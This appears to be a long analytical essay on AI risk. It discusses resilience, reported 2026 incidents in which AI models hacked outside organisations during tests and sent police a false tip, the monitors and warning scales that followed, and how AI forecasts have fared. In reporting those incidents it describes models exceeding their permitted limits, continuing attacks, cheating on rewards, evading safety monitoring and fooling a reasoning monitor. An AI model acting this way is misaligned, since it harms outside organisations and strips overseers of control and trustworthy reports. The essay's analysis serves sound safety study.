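
Resilience works only if defenders can match attackers and someone notices failures. Critics doubt that either condition will last. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough, and objects to setting risks aside as "speculative". The invoice agent's limits hold only if it can't find a flaw in the software that enforces them or persuade an employee to lift them. A far more capable agent might do both and leave the records looking normal.

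Narayanan and Kapoor think AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI, which they consider a better comparison than people working without it. In chess a person can add little to what the machine does, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They acknowledge that control is much easier if this is correct. Barak adds that defenders can have more computing power than attackers. He expects AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, where even a small hospital could afford a virtual security team working around the clock, but he is less sure about biological weapons.

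This reply works well against criminals and terrorists but is weaker against misaligned AI, because the people in the comparison need AI helpers they can trust. If those helpers share the hidden goals of the system they are meant to catch, they aren't really helping people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need something like Barak's bounded misalignment to be true, even though they don't rely on alignment. Limits that don't depend on AI, such as denying the system a network connection, are more robust but make the system less useful.

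Both arguments rely on audits, monitoring and many independent observers to detect hidden failures. These should expose a model that often misbehaves, but they are a poor defence against one that behaves well until misbehaving has a real chance of success, or against a slow loss of human influence in which no single event looks like a failure.

### What would count against this view

Several observations would weaken it, and each bears on a different premise.

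| Observation | Premise it would weaken |
|---|---|
| AI far outperforms trained teams at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI |
| AI agents carry out open-ended AI research that experts judge to be good | Progress will have no sudden break |
| A model secretly pursues a goal unrelated to its task, or a monitor covers for another model | Misalignment is bounded |
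| Misalignment grows from one generation of models to the next, despite serious efforts to reduce it | Releasing models step by step keeps faults small |
| Companies that drop their controls keep beating careful rivals | Markets and regulation will limit AI's power |
| Prepared responders with good AI tools can't contain an incident | Most failures are recoverable |

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the first test themselves, and their view now looks weakest on it. Alexander reported in 2026 that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. This doesn't quite refute their prediction, which was about geopolitical events and allowed the human teams to use simple automated tools. It also doesn't show that AI can talk people into harming themselves. But they chose forecasting because they thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at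 it. If AI clearly beat people there, that would be a good reason to doubt their judgement about other limits.

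## Whether recoverable failures lead to correction in time

If the risk of an unrecoverable AI failure is 1% a year and never changes, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the total risk is about 63%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the total risk over the century is about 9.5%. Over a thousand years, failure becomes nearly certain under the constant risk, but the total under the falling risk is still about 9.5%, because almost all of that risk comes in the first few decades.

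Experience is the most obvious thing that could reduce the risk. People suffer a recoverable failure, find out why it happened and make the next one less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to work for AI much as it has for cars. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will still apply to the first system that could take over. The AI Futures Project fears that AI will improve too fast for people to use what they learn. In a gradual loss of control, there may also be no clear failure to learn from.

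Learning from failures also has to reduce the risk faster than other changes increase it. If more capable AI raises the yearly risk by 30% a year while experience cuts it by 10%, the risk still grows by 17% a year (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). Starting from 1%, the cumulative risk reaches about 20% within ten years. These rates are invented, but they show that the risk could keep rising even if people learned something from every failure.

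### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is one industry where the risk fell for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold drop is equivalent to a fall of roughly 7% a year. If a 1% yearly risk fell at the same rate, the total risk over a century would be about 13%.

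The improvement depended on airlines hearing about one another's mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system for reporting such near misses, and had NASA run it so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

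Even aviation sometimes responds too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US regulator estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the model only after this second crash.

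Aviation also had advantages that AI may lack. Nobody can overlook a crashed airliner, investigators can usually recover its flight recorders, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. The industry had many accidents to learn from, and none of them left people unable to build safer aircraft.

### The incidents of 2026

AI failures are easier to miss. In 2026, OpenAI's agents and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the real systems of outside organisations during tests. Meta and Google confirmed their cases, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and *The Indian Express* reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

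Anthropic has published the most about how it discovered its incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

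That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. But *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model had also sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the company took more than two months to discover this. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

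| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Gathering records for METR |
| The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| The false tip to the police | 18 July | Over two months later | A wider review that began in July |

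In one respect this went better than the near miss at Dulles, because one company's disclosure led another to look for the same problem within days. But real-time monitoring caught none of the three incidents in the table. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, it had already built two models more capable than the one involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and both had caused incidents that the discovery came too late to help prevent.

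Working out the cause took longer still. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped on its own once it identified its target as real.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were biased towards believing whatever let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers re-ran the newest model from various points in the record, it carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. The company had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. Anyone who had accepted the July explanation might have fixed the network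 settings without correcting the models' behaviour.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is further evidence that the network error was only part of the problem. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

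### What changed in practice

The companies changed how they work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August, Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training, then restarted most of both with new safeguards. If a model tries to break out of a test, an automated monitor now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to keep tests offline by default, tell the model what it may and may not attack, and watch it as it works. The company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid when they argue for resilience.

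Some of the largest measures began before the public incidents, so they can't count as responses to them. In April Anthropic started a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 engineers to it, and froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Its staff flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because a company acted on small signs of trouble before a disaster. It also shows how much such efforts can miss, since the serious incidents came from tests run by outside partners, which the security effort had largely overlooked.

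In October, Anthropic disclosed a new group of unintended actions. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor its agents, according to *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian).

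Outsiders can partly check whether failures are corrected in time. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as its own employees do. Air crash investigators have similar access by law, whereas METR has it because Anthropic agreed.

There is some evidence that the models themselves have improved. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the most serious test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. If that fall carried over to the real world, it would be far steeper than aviation's. However, Mythos 5 was unusually bad on these measures, so almost any successor would have looked better. The newer models also wrote, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation before they did any harm.

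The US government has done less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC is using its existing powers over unfair or deceptive business practices. The companies have to answer its questions, but the investigation has so far given them no new rules for testing or containing models.

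### What leaders said

By late September, several AI executives had endorsed slowing the technology down, according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). AI companies had also backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

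Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the field. A company can put safety ahead of speed by itself, but a slowdown across the field needs rivals and governments to agree on rules and check that everyone follows them. Anthropic says it wants such a system as soon as possible. The statement may be sincere, but a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that would bind it only if its rivals joined.

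President Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation have shifted back and forth. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he accepted the idea of guardrails that don't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

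The table separates what people have done from what they have said, and adds who could undo it.

| Response | What it has changed | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | How the company tests models | Anthropic |
| The UK institute stops giving models internet access as standard | How the institute tests models | The institute |
| METR gets access to Anthropic's systems | What outsiders can check | Anthropic |
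| The FTC demands documents and testimony | What the companies must disclose to investigators | The FTC |
| Executives call for slower development | Nothing by itself | Anyone who made the call |
| Trump's statements on AI risk | A new task force, but no limit on developers | Trump |

So far, companies have quickly corrected the recoverable failures they noticed. But these failures have not led to anything like a regulator's power to ground an aircraft, which would work even if a company stopped cooperating.

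### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

People can also respond to a warning by preparing for the wrong thing. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world for readiness for epidemics. But the official COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

British pandemic planning centred on influenza. The government's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. Planners assumed that pandemic influenza would spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on coping with it, for instance by stockpiling antiviral drugs. They did much less to prepare for large-scale testing, tracing and quarantine. When COVID-19 arrived, the drugs were little help, and in March 2020 the government stopped trying to test and trace every case because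 it lacked the capacity.

Britain had received more relevant warnings from SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, both caused by coronaviruses, and its officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016. South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015, in which 38 people died. It then changed its laws so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day within weeks. South Korea seems to have learned more from a failure at home than Britain did from a rehearsal.

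The AI companies could make the same mistake as Britain. Anthropic found that each of its four incidents involved a single model that was working on its assigned task and did not coordinate with other models or try to hide what it had done. Sealed tests and better monitors are sensible protection against reckless models like these, but they may be much less useful against a model that conceals its aims.

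One of the new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, has already shown a related weakness. Anthropic found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as happening in a simulation. Other monitors would have caught the incident, so Anthropic is not relying on this one alone.

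### Why people may not heed a warning shot

A warning shot helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. The easiest mistake is to dismiss it. One researcher in the Institute for Security and Technology's Q&A says that people often write off worrying behaviour in AI products as "glitches". Ortutay and Chan quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calling arguments for the worst outcomes "sci-fi". People who suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their work look important have another reason to ignore a warning.

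People inside companies dismiss warnings too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in training tasks as false alarms. Even careful reviewers can make this mistake, because most flags can be false alarms when faults are rare. If 1% of tasks are faulty, and a monitor flags 95% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, only about 16% of its flags are real. A reviewer who has dismissed ten flags in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next. Anthropic has since made flags harder to dismiss.

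The best reply to this worry is that warnings can accumulate. One company's incident is easy to explain away, but it is harder to do that when models from four companies do similar things within a few months. This pattern seems to have changed some executives' minds, though it has not persuaded everyone.

People may also take a warning seriously but respond badly. In Barak's story of a "hot mess", a ban on new models after a terrorist attack creates the secrecy that leads to war. A developer could also make a mistake by punishing a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, which may only teach the model to hide that reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its runs. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training tasks after the July incidents, it changed the design so that models would not learn to evade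 the monitor.

A bad response to a recoverable failure is usually recoverable too, but correcting it takes time. Anthropic corrected its July explanation by September. Regulators eventually grounded the 737 MAX, but only after a second crash had killed 157 people.

The most worrying possibility is that people get no warning before a catastrophe. A misaligned system might wait to act until it can take over, or, as Christiano feared, people might stop every failure while it is small. The reckless systems of 2026 gave warnings long before they could take over, but a more patient system may give none.

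Researchers can create warnings deliberately, as carmakers do with crash tests, instead of waiting for an accident. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Nobody was harmed, and the company learned that faulty training tasks can produce this behaviour. The researchers chose tasks likely to make the model misbehave, so the experiment is better evidence about what causes the problem than about how common it is.

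### How far a warning would move the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much evidence might bring people together in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven who were worried about AI were all experts in relevant fields, while the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

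The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and could summarise each other's arguments well by the end. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

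The two groups also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. Even if ten such questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would be left.

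This result is less surprising than it looks because, as the researchers point out, if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with. The worried group cared most about questions about progress on alignment, while the sceptics cared more about questions about lethal technologies and actual examples of AI seeking power. The institute's later work on conditional trees found a similar split.

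Theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The incidents of 2026 partly provide that evidence. Models acted without permission on real systems, but Anthropic found that none of its models in the July cases had copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape. A sceptic could reasonably become more worried about careless AI agents without becoming much more worried about extinction.

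The groups' deeper disagreements included how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond to the danger. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. People who expect to have four more centuries to learn from mistakes have much less reason to fear any single mistake.

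Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what it meant that the sceptics had held to their views. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs longer arguments, because precedent is always against them. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good records counts heavily against this one. That is a fair reason to take the superforecasters' judgment seriously, but a weaker reason to wait for better evidence, because a failure that would finally persuade everyone might also be one that nobody can recover from.

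### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

If people will interpret the same incident differently, they could agree beforehand on how serious each kind of incident would be. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. It lists seven signs of trouble:

- secretly pursuing misaligned goals
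- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training
- gradually drifting out of alignment during use

It then defines five warning levels above normal operation.

| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
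| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

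A scale like this makes it harder to dismiss an incident as a glitch, because the people judging it have already said what would worry them. But IST left detailed countermeasures to later publications, and without an agreed response, a warning could start the argument the scale was meant to prevent.

The incidents of 2026 also fit the scale badly. Anthropic's models entered outside systems during controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, but they did real harm, which is one of the signs of Level 4. One of the scale's designers explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's Q&A that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and in these cases they could. Yet the published definition of Level 4 doesn't mention reversibility, and measurable harm is often repairable. Two officials could therefore rate the same incident very differently.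 Separate ratings for severity and recoverability would be clearer.

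## Whether scenarios improve judgement about AI risk

Each detail a writer adds to a story about the future makes the story less likely to come true, but often easier to believe. Psychologists have long known about this problem.

### Why detail is persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda to their subjects. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? When people had only these two options, 85% chose the second, as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report. That has to be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols,

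P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

One objection is that people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes a reply that draws on another version of the experiment. Each person saw only one of the two statements, listed among several others, and ranked the whole list, with 1 as the most probable. The average rank was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the plain bank teller. These people couldn't contrast the two statements, so that reading of "bank teller" can't explain the whole effect.

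The fallacy also affects forecasts, especially when the added detail is a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half of each group judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

| Outcome | Who answered | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
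|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Many of the forecasters had used scenarios in their work, yet they rated the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when the description also included an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman think people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and then don't adjust enough for the chance that the cause won't occur.

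The same thing can happen with a long story about AI. A reader who checks ten steps one at a time and finds each 80% likely may not notice that the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening as told.

The danger can still be substantial when each scenario is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make people underrate outcomes that could happen in many different ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe each have a 2% chance. A story about any one of them would sound improbable, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* gives the chance of that particular story, which is much lower than the chance of losing control by some route.

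Writing several scenarios doesn't solve the problem either. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that when he had experts imagine various political futures in detail, they raised their probability estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The experts who were usually better forecasters were more susceptible, apparently because they were more willing to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously.

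Suppose an official assigns a probability of 40% to slow AI progress, 40% to steady progress and 20% to rapid progress. After a week of reading vivid scenarios, the official raises these to 45%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each figure by 1.35 brings the total back to 100%, but rapid progress is now at about 30%. That is about ten points higher than before, perhaps only because the story about rapid progress was the most compelling.

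Something similar may have happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional trees. One superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose fourfold during the exercise, though the higher estimate could be more accurate. Anyone using a scenario to estimate a probability should write down an estimate before reading the scenario, then check afterwards whether any change came from evidence or only from how the story was told.

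Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. But they thought relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities could be "highly misleading".

### Experiments on scenario planning

Planners mostly use scenarios to make decisions, so how scenarios affect decisions matters more than how they affect probability estimates. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested the effect on decisions in an experiment with graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality, as measured in the study.

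Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran three field experiments with working experts judging long-range investments. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. An expert's opinion of an investment improved after a scenario in which it was useful and worsened after one in which it wasn't. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments.

A preference for flexibility is probably good when the future is so uncertain. But if experts' opinions follow whichever scenario they have just read, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. In the British government's 2026 set, for instance, the only scenario with very fast progress is also the one in which AI escapes control. Officials who use that set may favour policies that help in that scenario without asking how they would perform if fast progress went well.

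Neither experiment followed the decisions long enough to see whether they turned out well. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) write that the evidence is "mixed" on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision, and that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories. Their program of the same name generates one scenario for every outcome that a set of rules allows within a fixed number of events.

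They tested the program on the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and the program produced scenarios in which five of those pairs went to war. Three pairs were at war by the start of 2026, and all three were among the five. Picking five pairs at random would include all three only about 2% of the time (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13). In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the production stops of January 2024.

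The war result is less impressive than the 2% figure makes it look, because the researchers built the test after the wars had started and could have chosen countries and rules that suited what they knew. The test is still a useful model for judging a set of scenarios by whether the set included what later happened and how many false alarms it raised. Nobody can yet do this for scenarios about AI in 2030.

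### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* includes enough dates and numbers for people to check its predictions as those dates pass. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, AI takes about 18 months to make the progress predicted for one year. The group later raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The table gives some of the predictions behind these grades.

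| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models in mid-2026 | About six months | About seven months |
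| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The overall grade depends heavily on how the graders average. In February they averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%, and the project published that lower figure. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% or more, largely because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The graders later dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in the list.

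The project also grades its own predictions. It admits that some of those it got right were easy, and that some were already true when it published them.

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose the most likely answer on the main points, such as misalignment and government involvement, but knew that many details were unlikely. For example, they put the chance that an AI would have the particular goals they gave Agent-4 at perhaps 10 or 20%.

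Scenario writers can't just choose the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any one month is that it doesn't, so a two-year scenario written this way would be uneventful. But the chance of at least one extraordinary event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises. A fair grader should therefore give some credit for predicting the right kind of event, although this makes it easier for writers to excuse their misses.

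### The argument over its timeline model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* relied on time horizons, which measure the longest tasks AI can complete by the time those tasks take a skilled person. It extended the trend in time horizons to the point at which AI could replace the best programmers.

Lifland told AXRP that two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, had each found faults in the forecast's model, and that the team changed it in response. He rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. The team had also published a graph with the wrong curve. AI's time horizons have grown at 66% of the pace of that curve but 104% of the pace of a correct one, so the same measurements could make the forecast look far too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve a reader used.

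A more basic weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether that horizon will keep doubling faster. Suppose it needs ten more doublings and the first takes four months. The AI would get there in 40 months if every doubling took four months, but in 26 if each took 10% less time than the one before. FutureSearch (2025), which helped to write the forecast, thought superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected.

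According to Lifland, moving the story's events by a year would have taken so much rewriting that the forecasts mostly explained the writers' reasoning and didn't set the dates. Refuting the model therefore weakens the story less than it might seem to, but supporters also shouldn't treat the model as independent evidence for it.

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would be enough for AI to replace them. On these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But if AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings,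 or 44 months.

Kokotajlo is encouraged that two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue, give similar dates. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

The *AI 2027* team's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and later slipped to about 2030. In early 2026 he moved his median for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The public noticed little of this uncertainty. Lifland thinks the title was one reason many readers focused on the date, and says some were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast.

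### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

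Benjamin Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also underestimated the pace of AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a late 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alexander reports that top forecasters had that summer put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Prize problem within the year at 5%.

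*AI 2027* did better than most. Overall, events moved somewhat more slowly than it predicted, but revenue grew faster. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

These misses are closer to one large error about the trend than to dozens of separate errors. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, as well as revenue. The next error could be in the other direction. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

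Correcting an error about the pace of AI progress should still change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave median estimates of 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise their estimate of the risk from 1.8% to 3.4%. That is nearly double, but they would still disagree widely with someone who puts the risk at 50%.

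The relative success of *AI 2027* is better evidence about its writers than about the scenario method, because they already expected rapid progress and might have done equally well with a list of dates. A proper test, which no one has yet run, would randomly assign forecasters either to write a scenario or to spend the same time on ordinary research, then compare their accuracy.

### Why getting the pace right doesn't confirm a branch point

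The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that a committee's vote in October 2027 decides whether humanity survives. None of the grades test this claim, because the two endings share every event before the vote, and a correct prediction about programming or revenue fits both equally well.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why this matters:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the first view is true) / P(evidence, if the second view is true)

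Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the vote is decisive and that people had already lost their chance when OpenBrain let its models reason in a form nobody could read. They would predict the same benchmark scores and revenue for 2026 in either case. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay even however many of those predictions come true.

Pace is somewhat relevant, because one vote can matter so much only if AI improves enormously within months. But the predictions graded so far cover the period before AI takes over most AI research, and the steep acceleration comes after that. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 forecasts, has a similar gap. It marks as wrong the claim that secret algorithms would give America a durable lead, but the claims about a formal government AI project and an "intelligence explosion"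 are still unresolved.

The mistakes in *AI 2027* may reveal more about its branch point than its successes. The branch point is a vote inside one company, which is decisive only if that company is well ahead. The leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of one another, so if one slowed down, another could overtake it. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, in which two rivals are a month behind OpenBrain, may now be the better guide. In that story, shutting down Agent-4 achieves much less.

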